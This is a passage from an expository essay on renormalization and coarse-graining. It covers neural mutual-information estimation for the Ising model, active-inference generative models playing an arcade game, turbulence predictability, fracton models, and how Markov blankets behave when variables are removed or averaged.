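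Mutual information is hard to calculate for large systems because the number of possible surroundings grows exponentially with their size. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) replaces the calculation with a matching task. One network summarises blocks. A second network receives summaries paired with surroundings, some from the same snapshot and some from different ones, and learns to tell which pairs match. How well it does this sets a lower limit on the mutual information, and both networks are trained together to raise that limit. The new program, RSMI-NE, is several orders of magnitude faster than the original.

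The extra speed made it practical to repeat the search at many temperatures and buffer widths. The results below are for the Ising magnet with four-by-four blocks of sites.

| Temperature | Weights in the best summary | Mutual information as the buffer widens |
|---|---|---|
| Well below critical | Equal for all 16 sites | Stays at 1 bit |
| Critical | Mostly on the 12 sites at the block's edge | Falls by about 6% with each doubling of the width |
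| Well above critical | Random | Falls exponentially |

At low temperature, the single bit that any two regions share is the direction in which the whole magnet points. For dominoes whose interactions favor lying side by side, two regions share two bits, because at low temperature the dominoes settle into one of four regular arrangements.

At the critical temperature, the program gives almost no weight to the four sites in the middle of the block. In a magnet with couplings only between nearest neighbours, the edge sites form a Markov blanket around the middle, so once they are known, the middle sites add no information about the spins outside the block. The 2017 result could not show this, because a two-by-two block has no middle sites. If the four middle spins pointed opposite to the rest, they would hardly affect the block's summary, whereas they would count for a quarter of the votes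 in a majority vote. Below the critical temperature, the middle sites indicate the magnet's direction as well as the edge sites do, so weighting all sites equally loses no information.

The weights also depend on the width of the buffer. A narrow buffer leads to edge weights both slightly above and slightly below the critical temperature. With a wider buffer, the weights become equal below the critical temperature and random above it. The best summary of a block therefore depends on how far away the learner needs to predict.

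Independent runs on the same data can also end with different weights. For the dominoes at low temperature, some runs produced weights that respond to columns, and others produced weights that respond to small squares. Both kinds identify the same four arrangements but label them differently. Two copies of the program could therefore use different coarse variables that carry the same information about distant regions.

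Gökmen and colleagues cite a proof that, at least for critical systems in equilibrium, the best summaries pick out the relevant quantities of the renormalization group, so the criterion rests on more than a few successful examples. But people still chose the grid, the square blocks, the number of two-valued outputs per block, and the restriction of the summary to a weighted sum. They also decided what counts as distant by setting the width of the buffer.

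The program learns what to record about a block, but it does not set the block's edges. It can still reveal a boundary indirectly. For a cold magnet, it learned to weight the spins in a block equally. This amounts to a majority vote, which preserves the wall between two large domains.

### Learning which variables belong together

Renormalising generative models leave more of the grouping to the program. They come from active inference, an approach developed in neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as parts of a single inference process. Each model is a stack of levels. A state at one level stands for a short sequence of events at the level below, so higher levels cover larger regions and longer times.

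Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *From pixels to planning*. They fixed the grouping in advance, dividing each image into small squares of neighbouring pixels and then combining the squares four at a time, much as Kadanoff combined sites into boxes. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and let the program form its own groups. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026) set out the whole procedure step by step in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* and translated the original software into Python.

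The program first measures the mutual information between every two variables over time, for example between the colours of two pixels. This gives a table I with an entry I_ij for each pair. The program then looks for the group with the largest total

Σ z_i × z_j × I_ij

where z_i is 1 if variable i is in the group and 0 if it is not, and the group may not exceed a set size. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 108, so the program uses a shortcut. It calculates the table's principal eigenvector, which gives each variable a score for belonging to the most strongly connected group, and takes the variables with the highest scores. It removes this group and repeats the process until every variable has been assigned.

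Next, the program numbers each distinct pattern that occurs in a group, and these numbers are the group's states. In an example from Zaghw and colleagues, two binary variables go through the patterns 00, 01, 01 and 11, so the sequence of states is 1, 2, 2, 3. The program also records which state follows which. State 2 leads once to itself and once to state 3, so the program separates these alternatives into two "paths", or rules for what comes next.

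Each group then passes its current state and path up to the next level at intervals, such as every second step. The higher level treats these summaries as its data and repeats the same procedure. Groups that never change drop out. Once the stack is complete, a state at a high level also predicts how each group below it will start and which path it will follow.

This rule would group the two spins in each noisy pair of the dimer model, because they share almost a full bit with each other and nothing with any other variable. It groups variables that are strongly tied to one another, which is close to the definition of an object. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule would treat the pairs very differently, because it selects for influence at a distance, which an isolated object doesn't have. A learner built to recognise objects would need something like the first rule, and one built to predict the large-scale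 behaviour of a material would need something like the second.

The grouping rule is also partly arbitrary, because people choose the maximum size of a group. With a limit of 32 pixels, an object that covered 40 pixels would have to be split between groups.

### An arcade game without a separate ball

Friston and colleagues designed a small game to test the learned grouping. The game has 108 pixels. A ball bounces around, a paddle moves along the bottom row, rows of targets disappear when the ball hits them, and bombs fall towards the paddle. The program also has three channels for rewards, penalties and the position of the paddle.

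The program sorted the 111 channels into 19 groups, using 10,000 frames of random play. Only six groups passed summaries upward: three groups of pixels and one group for each non-pixel channel. The other 13 were probably parts of the screen that never change. The largest group of pixels went through 288 distinct patterns.

The program then watched about 170 more games of random play, keeping only the states that could lead to a reward or that followed one. It then played 50 games itself and earned the maximum of 11 rewards in each, without a loss. It needed only about 0.4% of the moves between situations that the game's rules allow.

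These results show that the groups are good enough for playing this game, but not that they match what a person would see on the screen. No group can match the ball, because each group is a fixed set of pixels and the ball moves. Since the ball travels over much of the screen and only three pixel groups carry information upward, each of these groups probably covers a large area. The ball then shows up as a change in the state of whichever group it is crossing. A row of targets is the most likely to match a group, because its targets all vanish together and so share a lot of information.

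The model has about a thousand top-level states. Each describes the whole screen over two time steps, without representing the ball as a separate part. A person who knows how the ball bounces in one corner can predict how it will bounce in another, but this model has to learn the two situations separately. Friston and colleagues (2024) call such models "necessarily brittle" because they don't recognise events they haven't encountered. They also note that the video version compresses entire scenes, which may contain several objects as well as textures and backgrounds.

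The earlier version with fixed squares recognised things better, but only because people supplied the categories. It correctly identified 95.1% of 1,000 handwritten digits after 10,000 training images, of which it used about a fifth. The researchers had given its top level ten states because there are ten digits.

Friston and colleagues also gave the game-playing program its agent boundary. They write that the agent starts with its Markov blanket, meaning its channels for sensing and acting, but with nothing inside. The program keeps pixels, rewards, penalties and paddle position separate until the top level, so it never has to discover which part of the screen it controls.

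Once the program plays well, it can simplify its model by merging states that predict the same current and future rewards, penalties and paddle positions. Situations that look different on the screen can then become one state. This coarse-graining depends on the learner's goals, as with Israeli and Goldenfeld's second kind of redundant detail, so a program rewarded for something else would merge different situations.

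Zaghw and colleagues found in tests that their Python version behaves like the original software. They left comparisons with other kinds of machine learning as a next step. In a simplified version of the game Pong, the Python program's own grouping matched the original in 51 of 58 groups. The other seven probably differed because some variables had tied scores and the two programs ordered them differently. The agent played the same way with either grouping. So even at a single resolution, two learners with the same data and nearly the same method can draw some boundaries differently and still behave the same way.

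The link to the renormalization group is also looser here than in Koch-Janusz and Ringel's work. The model has the same form at every level, but nobody has tracked couplings towards a fixed point. Zaghw and colleagues call the procedure renormalization "in the operational sense" and leave a formal treatment for later.

### Reading a trained network by scale

Both kinds of program have coarse-graining built into their design. Most neural networks don't, but they may still learn to separate coarse structure from fine. Greenspan and colleagues propose to look for this separation in trained networks. They distinguish implicit renormalisation, the coarse-graining a network does itself during training or use, from explicit renormalisation, which an analyst imposes afterwards, for example by grouping neurons into clusters or keeping only the strongest components of the network's activity. The analyst's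 cutoff should match the finest detail the network has learned, or be deliberately coarser.

Their main example of the implicit kind is diffusion models, the image generators that learn to remove noise. The designers still supply part of the scale by choosing the sequence of noise levels, while training determines what the network represents at each level. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that the relevant features of an image are those that remain predictive across many noise levels.

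They also point out where the comparison with physics fails. The renormalization group changes the couplings of a theory that covers all possible patterns, whereas a diffusion model adds noise to individual images and learns to approximately reverse the process. Kadanoff's boxes have no reverse step, and even a diffusion model has to estimate the missing detail.

Language models are a harder case because nobody trains them on an ordered series of scales. They track features that change slowly over a text, such as topic, setting and speaker, and features that change from word to word, such as grammar. Length of text is therefore one candidate for a scale. Another is the strength of different patterns in the network's internal activity. Greenspan and colleagues warn that these scales need not coincide, and they treat relating them as a central problem.

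An analyst also needs to know which parts of a network count as close together. Koch-Janusz and Ringel could use distance on the grid, but in a neural network "near" might mean neighbouring pixels, neighbouring words or similar internal activity. The choice can matter even in physics. The critical Ising model can be rewritten exactly in different variables, and averaging only over nearby points in those variables mixes distant spins in the original model. The same coarse-graining could therefore be local for one learner and nonlocal for another with different observables.

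Much of the programme is still a proposal. It aims to guarantee that disturbing the details an analyst has discarded cannot change a chosen behaviour of the network by more than a stated amount. Researchers could test a proposed coarse description by disturbing those details and measuring how much the behaviour changes. If it changed too much, the analyst might have chosen the wrong scale or cutoff, or a detail that seems to fade under coarse-graining might still control what happens at large scales. Greenspan and colleagues expect strict guarantees first in simple models and acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken in realistic ones.

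Their two main planned products are a simple theoretical model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting features at several scales from real networks. Some supporting work already exists, including software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy and a proposal for a scale based on how language models divide text into pieces. Because researchers know the correct levels in the artificial data, they can check whether a tool finds those levels or produces its own.

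## When small-scale detail still decides the large scale

In magnets and diffusing clouds, most microscopic detail doesn't affect large-scale behaviour because these systems meet a few conditions. Their parts are alike, so any block can stand for any other of the same size. They have simple symmetries, such as looking the same from every site. Each part influences only its near neighbours, and the small and large scales are widely separated. *Network Renormalization* (Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to extend renormalization to networks, which often meet none of these conditions.

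The first step, dividing the system into equal blocks, is already a problem in a network. Suppose everyone in the world knows 100 people and these circles hardly overlap. Then about 10,000 people lie within two steps of any one person, 100 million within four, and everyone within five. Doubling the length scale little more than twice therefore expands a block from one person's acquaintances to all of humanity. Researchers have tried other ways of forming blocks. One method groups nodes connected by short paths, and another merges nodes to preserve the slow, large-scale movements of a random walker on the network. The two methods may produce different boundaries.

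Gabrielli and colleagues point out that models of the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 epidemic based only on aggregate networks did not capture what happened among individual firms and people.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at each step, one of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches order one in about 33 steps, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the time for which a forecast stays useful as

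T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

where δ₀ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will accept and λ is the growth rate. Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten more doublings.

The formula still allows a forecast of any length, given a precise enough measurement. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that forecasts of some fluids have a fixed time limit that no improvement in measurement can extend. Turbulent air contains eddies of every size from about a millimetre to a kilometre or more, so there is no gap in scale below which a forecaster could safely ignore the detail. An error in the eddies of one size spreads to eddies twice as large in roughly the time the smaller ones take to turn over. This time shrinks to 63% with each halving of size. An error therefore reaches the largest eddies within about 2.7 of their turnover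 times, the sum of 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …, however small the eddies in which it began.

In a real fluid the series stops at the scale where viscosity smooths the flow. The logarithmic formula applies again below that scale, but this helps little in practice. For ordinary wind, Valadão and colleagues use a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces) of about a billion. By their formula, extending the forecast by one turnover time of the largest eddies would then require an initial error about 10¹³⁷⁰⁰ times smaller.

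Long before that, the random motion of molecules would interfere. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, simulated this with a shell model, which represents the flow at each scale by a single complex number and leaves out positions in space. In their equations for air near the ground, the molecular noise had a strength of about 10⁻³⁹ in natural units. They started many runs from the same state and gave each its own noise. The runs diverged first at the smallest scales and then at larger and larger ones. By their formula, the noise randomises eddies 10 centimetres across in about two seconds and eddies a kilometre across in about 17 minutes.

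The averages stayed predictable. Two different kinds of noise led to the same probability distribution of speeds at a given scale and time. A learner could therefore predict how often gusts of a given strength occur, but not when a particular gust will come. In the terms used for the earlier cases, molecular noise is irrelevant to the statistics of the large eddies, but it determines which path they take. Small differences also spread without limit under rule 146, but they never reached the coarse picture there, as they do in this model of turbulence. Bandak and colleagues say it is an open question whether real fluids behave the same way.

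Valadão and colleagues also tested a tiny disturbance, closer to that of a literal butterfly, at scales where viscosity dominates. Viscosity first shrank it, in some cases by several powers of ten, and then what remained grew exponentially. When the model included molecular noise, the disturbance shrank only until it was indistinguishable from the noise. It would therefore make little sense to blame a later storm on such a disturbance, since the molecular noise alone would have changed the weather just as much.

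### A parameter that shrinks and still matters

Turbulence is a hard case because the learner's target is a particular path. The Ising magnet above four dimensions is more surprising because the problem affects an average. No such magnet exists in our three-dimensional world, but the case is useful because physicists know the right answer. Fluctuations no longer affect the critical exponents above four dimensions, so Landau's simple theory predicts them correctly.

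In that theory, a magnet with no outside field settles at the magnetization *m* that minimises

½*rm*² + ¼*um*⁴

where *r* is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature and is negative below it, and *u* is a positive coupling. Below the critical temperature, the minimum lies at

*m* = √(−*r*/*u*)

so the magnetization vanishes as the 1/2 power of the distance from the critical temperature.

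Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* how the renormalization group first seemed to contradict this. Under coarse-graining, *u* has the exponent *y* = 4 − *d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, *u* halves each time the length scale doubles, so it is irrelevant. But setting it to zero gives a magnetization exponent of 3/4 instead of 1/2. When the temperature is 0.01% below its critical value, this makes the predicted magnetization about ten times too small, ignoring constant factors.

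The mistake is visible in the formula for *m*, which has *u* in the denominator. If *u* is zero, nothing limits the magnetization below the critical temperature, and the theory has no stable state. Michael Fisher showed in the early 1980s how to repair the calculation. Let *t* be the distance from the critical temperature. Coarse-graining by a factor of *t*^(−1/2) makes a block about as wide as the correlation length and multiplies *u* by *t*^(1/2). This multiplies the factor 1/√*u* in the magnetization by *t*^(−1/4), which changes the wrong *t*^(3/4) into the correct *t*^(1/2).

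Physicists call a parameter like *u* dangerously irrelevant. Fisher emphasised that the renormalization group itself was sound, and that the error was to assume that the result changes smoothly as *u* goes to zero. Whether *u* is dangerous also depends on the observable. *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension* (2024) notes that *u* is harmless for the magnet's response to a weak field, because the leading formula for that response does not contain *u*. A learner that measured only this response could drop *u* and still get the exponent right, and would discover its mistake only when it measured the magnetization.

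The edges of a finite magnet matter too. Berche and colleagues report simulations of five-dimensional magnets whose opposite faces join, so they have no edges. Quadrupling the width of these magnets at the critical temperature multiplies their response to a weak field by 32. In *Finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension*, Wittmann and Young (2014) found that with free edges the factor at the same temperature is only 16. It returns to 32 at a slightly different temperature, where the finite sample responds most strongly. Researchers disagree about how far *u* also alters the correlations inside a finite sample. Wittmann and Young find that *u* alters the scaling only of fluctuations of the sample as a whole, while Berche and colleagues extend the altered scaling to the correlation length.

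### Fractons and the number of layers

In fracton models, the large-scale description depends on the number of sites in the grid. The best-known example, the X-cube model, has a qubit, or two-state quantum unit, on every edge of a cubic grid whose opposite faces join to form a three-dimensional torus. Its energy depends on groups of twelve qubits around each cube and groups of four that meet at each corner.

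The model has many ground states, meaning states of lowest energy. For a grid L sites wide in each direction, *Fracton Topological Order, Generalized Lattice Gauge Theory and Duality* (2016) derived

log₂(number of ground states) = 6L − 3

for odd L. *Isotropic Layer Construction and Phase Diagram for Fracton Topological Phases* (2017) extended the result to grids of any width, including different widths in the three directions. The formula gives 57 for L = 10 and 63 for L = 11, so adding one site in each direction multiplies the number of ground states by 64.

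Shirley, Slagle and colleagues (2017), in *Fracton Models on General Three-Dimensional Manifolds*, explain where the factor comes from. Coarse-graining an X-cube grid by one site in one direction splits off a flat layer that is itself a complete quantum system, called the toric code. On a torus, this layer has four ground states whatever its size. Going from L = 11 to L = 10 removes one layer in each of three directions, so the number of ground states falls by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In an ordinary coarse-graining step, the discarded variables leave behind only adjusted couplings, but here each step leaves whole layers with their own ground states.

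The grid also determines which objects can move. On the cubic grid, a single particle, called a fracton, cannot move, though a pair can travel within a plane. Shirley and colleagues applied the same local energy rule to a grid formed by many small overlapping spheres. There, the corresponding particles could move freely in every direction, and there were eight ground states. A learner that could track the particles but not see the grid would find immobile objects in one material and mobile ones in the other, with no visible reason for the difference.

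These models have similar parts and local interactions, so the problem must have another cause. Gorantla, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *The low-energy limit of some exotic lattice theories and UV/IR mixing*, trace it to symmetry. An ordinary magnet has a small, fixed number of symmetries, but these models have separate ones for each row, column or plane, so the number grows with the size of the grid. Neighbouring rows can then behave quite differently, and averaging over them does not produce a smooth field.

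Gorantla and colleagues show one result of this in a simpler model on a flat grid. If the grid grows while the spacing between sites stays fixed, the energies of all the lightest excitations fall to zero. If the spacing shrinks while the overall size stays fixed, one kind of excitation keeps a finite energy and the energies of the others become infinite. Which excitations exist at low energy therefore depends on the order in which a physicist makes the system large and the grid fine. They call this dependence of long distances on short ones UV/IR mixing, after the physicists' terms ultraviolet (short distances) and infrared (long distances). The X-cube model has the same problem. According to *Quantum Field Theory of X-Cube Fracton Topological Order and Robust Degeneracy* (2017), its smooth version has infinitely many ground states unless physicists restore a smallest length.

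Shirley and colleagues propose adapting the renormalization group to these models by letting each coarse-graining step freely add or remove flat layers. Under this rule, the X-cube model is a fixed point. The learner still has to record the number of layers to know how many ground states there are. It does not need this number to predict everyday measurements, because the ground states look the same in any small region. But the number matters for storing quantum information, because the choice of ground state can hold data that local disturbances cannot easily damage.

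Mixing of scales need not persist in large systems. In *When Renormalisation Remembers*, Abel (2026) calls ordinary renormalization memoryless because the coarse theory works by itself once the fine variables are removed. Abel then builds a quantum model in which variables at very different scales stay correlated. Adjusting the couplings can absorb ordinary correlations, but entanglement between scales may produce effects that no local theory can reproduce. In this model, the entanglement becomes diluted as the volume grows, and renormalization becomes memoryless again.

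Such mixing interests physicists partly because of two numbers that some of them regard as failures of scale separation. The square of the Higgs boson's mass is a relevant parameter with *y* close to 2. The Higgs mass is about 10¹⁷ times smaller than the energy at which quantum gravity should matter, so this parameter would have to be tuned to about one part in 10³⁴ in the fine theory. The cosmological constant, which acts as the energy of empty space, is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple estimate from the same scale. Other physicists reply that these estimates assume a cutoff and that a measured parameter may need no further explanation. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, goes further and questions whether large-scale physics must always rest on small-scale physics, but presents this as a possibility to explore.

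### Organisms and machines

Living things are made of unlike parts, and a very small part can have a large effect on the whole organism. In sickle-cell disease, one DNA base in the gene for a haemoglobin chain has changed from A to T, so the chain contains the amino acid valine in place of glutamic acid. The altered haemoglobin molecules stick together after they release their oxygen, and bend red blood cells into stiff sickle shapes that block small vessels. People who inherit the change from both parents have the disease, while those with one altered copy usually have few symptoms or none.

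The human genome has about three billion bases. This one has such a large effect because the body copies it into every new cell and uses it repeatedly as an instruction. An adult has roughly 25 trillion red cells, each containing about 270 million haemoglobin molecules, so this single base affects the structure of some 7 × 10²¹ molecules.

Changing the last letter of the same word from G to A would leave the protein unchanged, because GAA also stands for glutamic acid. The genetic code assigns 64 possible words to 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so different words can have the same meaning, much as Israeli and Goldenfeld's tables gave several blocks the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed their grouping on the systems they studied, whereas the cell itself uses the genetic code to make proteins.

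Machines can be just as sensitive. In a Belgian election in 2003, a voting computer gave a candidate 4,096 votes too many. That is exactly 2¹², and the accepted explanation is that one stored bit flipped. The same fault in the lowest bit would have added only one vote, although the two bits are physically alike. A similar bit in a delivery robot might decide whether it turns left or right.

These examples suggest that agents are systems in which particular small details continue to have large effects. Memory preserves the detail, and amplification lets it affect something much larger. This would distinguish an agent from a hot magnet, whose details average out, and from turbulent air, which amplifies every disturbance without preserving any of them. A bird can remember for months where it hid a seed, while nearly everything else about that day stops affecting its behaviour.

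Memory and amplification are not enough to make an agent. A jukebox stores a number that determines which song fills the room, but few people would call it an agent. It senses very little and doesn't adjust its behavior to the results. The claim also leaves out how much of agents' effort goes into keeping details from having large effects. For example, a person's body temperature stays near 37°C in summer and winter, and cells repair most damage to their DNA. At best, then, selective memory and amplification are necessary for an agent, and the selection includes suppressing most details as well as keeping a few.

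In brains, it can be hard to tell which details belong in which group. Papo and Buldú (2025), in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, note that network models usually treat all nodes at a given scale as nearly identical. But neurons come in many types, and the models generally leave out glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons in humans and help regulate the connections between them. Papo and Buldú ask whether statistical physics can work at all with so many different kinds of part. Variety can also make a network less sensitive, however. They cite work in which differences in excitability between neurons damp the network's response to some inputs and make it less prone to abrupt changes of state.

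Where these effects depend on a few identifiable details, a coarse model could include those details as variables. This works well for sickle-cell disease, where the model needs only one extra variable, the number of altered copies of the gene a person has (zero, one or two). A learner could find this variable without seeing any DNA. On average, a quarter of the children of two carriers have the disease and half are carriers, which points to a single inherited factor. Geneticists established this pattern from blood tests on families in 1949, long before anyone could read a gene. The variable predicts who will have the disease, but not exactly how severe it will be, because other genes affect severity.

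Averaging alone would not have found this switch, because a learner that recorded only the proportion of each base in long stretches of DNA would lose the altered base among the others. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's rule, which keeps the information a small region carries about distant ones, could in principle pick it out. The data would have to include people with and without the change, because a base that never varies has no mutual information with anything.

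The reply is weaker for computers. One gigabyte of memory holds eight billion bits, and the program determines which of them matter at any moment. A bit that makes a robot turn left may store part of a photograph a second later. A full list of switches would have to include when each one matters, which would make it nearly the program itself. Even that list would not be enough to answer every question about the future of a machine that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. The reply fails for turbulence, because the disturbances come from molecules everywhere in the air and no short list of them would be enough.

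A researcher could use this difference to test the claim about agents by changing one small detail at a time and recording how often the large-scale behaviour changes. In a hot magnet almost no change would matter, and in turbulence almost every change would eventually alter the path. If the claim is right, only a small share of the changes would matter in an organism, and the same ones would keep mattering for a long time. Computers might fail the second part, since the important bits move around, unless the researcher tracked what each bit stands for instead of where it is stored.

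The switches also affect whether a coarse learner can recognise an agent. Suppose two delivery robots differ only in the bit that decides their next turn. A learner that registers only shape, weight and temperature would draw the same object boundary around each, then see one turn left and the other right from what looked like the same state. It could treat the turn as random, or it could infer a hidden switch and look for what sets it. Only the second approach could reveal that the robot turns in response to something it sensed earlier, and the learner would need to know this to recognise an agent boundary.

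## Markov blankets when variables are removed or averaged

If a learner overlooks the bit that decides a robot's next turn, its description is missing a variable. Markov blankets are a common formal account of an agent's boundary, and we can use them to work out how a missing variable affects that boundary.

The smallest example is a chain of three variables, A – B – C, in which A and C affect each other only through B. For a learner that knows B, learning C adds no information about A:

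P(A, C | B) = P(A | B) × P(C | B)

Suppose the three variables are neighbouring spins in the one-dimensional magnet with K = 1. A and C agree 79% of the time, so knowing one helps predict the other. But if B points up, A points up with probability 88%, whichever way C points. B therefore screens A from C and is A's Markov blanket. The conditional mutual information I(A : C | B) measures how much information A and C share once B is known, and here it is zero.

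*Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* applies the idea to living things. A bacterium's membrane and actin filaments separate its internal chemistry from its surroundings, and sense organs and muscles do the same for a brain. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

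### Which variables a learner can drop

*Abstract Markov Random Fields* (2024) gives a general rule for removing variables from a graph in which a line joins any two variables that depend on each other directly. When some variables are removed, a new line joins two remaining variables if they were connected by a path that ran only through removed variables.

A blanket therefore survives the loss of any variable inside or outside it, because every path across the boundary still passes through an observed member of the blanket. It can fail when a learner drops part of the blanket itself. For example, a learner that registers nothing deep in a mouse's brain can still use the mouse's sense organs and muscles as a blanket. But if it also fails to register the ears, a cat's hiss and the activity in the mouse's brain remain linked, however much the learner knows about the eyes and whiskers.

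Averaging a blanket weakens it less than removing it does. In the chain with K = 1, the spins just to the left and right of a block of three share about 0.08 bits of information when nothing is known about the block. Knowing only the majority of the block's three spins cuts this to about 0.001 bits, so the averaged blanket no longer screens perfectly but still blocks nearly all of the shared information.

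A badly chosen summary can make distant, otherwise independent variables strongly dependent. Zhang and Gopalakrishnan (2025), in *Conditional Mutual Information and Information-Theoretic Phases of Decohered Gibbs States*, describe a row of sites in which each pair of neighbours holds two copies of the same random bit. Each inner site therefore has two bits, one shared with each neighbour, while the two end sites have one each. The end bits are independent. Suppose a learner records only whether the two bits at each inner site are equal. If an even number of inner sites have unequal bits, the two end bits must match; otherwise they must differ. Given these records, each end bit determines the other, so the two ends share one full bit of information, however long the row is.

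This link is perfect only if each site copies its neighbour exactly. If one neighbouring pair in ten disagrees, the ends of the row share about 0.12 bits of information given the summaries when there are three inner sites, and about 0.001 bits when there are 13.

Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, prove that when a summary replaces a block in a one-dimensional chain, the dependence that remains between the neighbours on its two sides, given the summary, is at most the information about those neighbours that the summary loses. To keep a boundary thin, a learner should therefore preserve the information a block carries about its immediate neighbours. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's program preserves information about distant regions instead, so it may produce a different summary.

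### Removing spins from a grid

Removing every second spin from a chain leaves another chain with couplings only between neighbours, so a single spin still screens left from right. In a square grid, each spin has four neighbours, which form its blanket. Adding up the probabilities for the two states of one spin gives

2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)]

where each of the four neighbours s₁ to s₄ is +1 or −1. This equals 2 cosh 4K if all four agree, 2 cosh 2K if one differs from the other three, and 2 if they split evenly. Couplings between pairs can't reproduce all three values. The result needs a coupling of ⅛ ln cosh 4K for each of the six pairs, including pairs on opposite sides of the removed spin, and a further coupling among all four spins.

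Removing half of the spins in a chessboard pattern leaves a new square grid, turned by 45 degrees. Each pair of nearest neighbours on this grid shared two removed spins, so it receives the pair coupling twice. Diagonal neighbours shared only one, so they receive it once. The lecture notes *ising model 2* (2014) use the same three kinds of coupling. For K = 0.5, about 12% below the critical temperature, the couplings have the following values.

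| Coupling on the new grid | Formula | Value at K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | ¼ ln cosh 4K | 0.331 |
| Diagonal neighbours | ⅛ ln cosh 4K | 0.166 |
| Four spins around a square | ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K | −0.051 |

The negative value means that squares with one odd spin out are slightly more likely than the pair couplings alone would make them.

Each spin now interacts directly with eight others, its four nearest neighbors and four diagonal ones. *Absence of Phase Transition for Antiferromagnetic Potts Models* notes the same for a related magnet. The spin's Markov blanket is still exact, but it has doubled from four spins to eight.

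The next round of removal enlarges the blankets much more. The spins to be removed are now diagonal neighbours of one another, so they form a connected network across the whole grid. A path through this network joins any two remaining spins, so by the rule above all the remaining spins can become directly coupled. The exact blanket of a single spin, which grew from four spins to eight in the previous round, now includes every other remaining spin. *Phase Transitions in Nonlinear Filtering* (2014) states the general result that a coarse-grained version of such a system usually has no exact blankets of limited size.

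The screening is lost because details are discarded, not because sites are grouped. *Quantum Graphical Models and Belief Propagation* (2007) points out that grouping sites into larger blocks preserves the screening if each block keeps all its details.

An approximation can also hide the problem. *A New Approach to Real Space Renormalization Group Treatment of Ising Model* (2018) recounts an early treatment in which Kadanoff dropped the four-spin coupling and used K' = ⅜ ln cosh 4K. This formula adds the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one, so each spin has four neighbours again. But the Markov blanket is small only because of the approximation, which also puts the critical point at K = 0.507 instead of 0.441.

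### When an approximate boundary lasts

A boundary can still be useful if distant spins have very little influence past it. That influence depends on the hidden spins, which carry it between visible ones. If the hidden spins are disordered when the visible spins are held fixed in some pattern, a change in one place affects only the hidden spins nearby, and the new couplings fade quickly with distance. If the hidden spins can become ordered, a distant change can affect all of them.

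The formula for the chain shows where this goes wrong for a square grid that keeps one spin in four. Suppose the visible spins alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Their effects on a hidden spin between two of them then cancel, so that spin only links its two hidden neighbours. Summing it out gives a coupling of ½ ln cosh 2K between those neighbours, which themselves form a square grid. This grid orders when its coupling exceeds 0.441, which requires K above about 0.76. Below the corresponding temperature, about 58% of the critical temperature, the hidden spins can be mostly up or mostly down, and visible spins at any distance can tip them from one state to the other.

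*Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007) calls the property that fails here "almost Markovian", meaning that the influence of distant spins fades to zero with distance for every pattern of nearby spins. For this spacing, mathematicians have proved that the property holds up to K of about 0.60. It therefore holds for the magnet with K = 0.5, even though that magnet is below its critical temperature.

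The failure is also less serious than it sounds, because at K = 0.76 about 99.7% of the spins point the same way, so a large chessboard of alternating visible spins practically never occurs. A learner could ignore this pattern unless it needed its boundary to hold in every picture rather than only in typical ones.

In *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, van Enter proves that block averages can also have this problem at low temperatures, whatever the external field. But coarser descriptions sometimes do better than finer ones. *Graded cluster expansion for lattice systems* (2011) shows that block averages in a two-dimensional magnet above its critical temperature are well behaved if the blocks are large enough. When the external field is not zero, increasing the spacing between visible spins can also remove the problem.

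Bertoni and Renes compared all 65,536 ways of summarising a two-by-two block of spins as one up-or-down value. In a very hot magnet, copying one of the four spins preserves the most information about the block's surroundings. Nearer the critical temperature, a majority vote with a suitable rule for ties does best, and copying one spin does poorly.

How thick a good approximate boundary must be depends on the Markov length, the distance over which the leftover dependence between inside and outside falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). A boundary ten Markov lengths thick reduces that dependence about 22,000-fold. Zhang and Gopalakrishnan prove that the Markov length stays finite in sufficiently hot classical systems with short-range couplings, even if a learner sees each site through its own noisy or lossy detector. Their proof requires the losses at different sites to be independent, and it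 does not cover every way of averaging over blocks.

Most quantum systems have no exact blankets even before a learner discards anything, so they need an approximate version. *High-temperature Gibbs states are uniformly Markovian and trivial* (2026) proves that the leftover dependence also falls exponentially with distance in quantum systems at high temperatures. It does not always do so at low temperatures. Zhang and Gopalakrishnan describe materials for quantum computing in which measuring the middle links the two ends, however far apart they are.

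### Blankets made of blankets

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view of coarse-graining in *Parcels and particles*. Their procedure finds Markov blankets, combines each blanket with what it encloses, and then finds new blankets at the next level.

The procedure starts from a table of how strongly each state influences the rate of change of every other. It takes the most strongly connected state as the first internal state. The blanket of that state contains the states that influence it, the states it influences, and any other states that influence the ones it influences. This last group is included because two causes of one effect become linked once the effect is known. For example, if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

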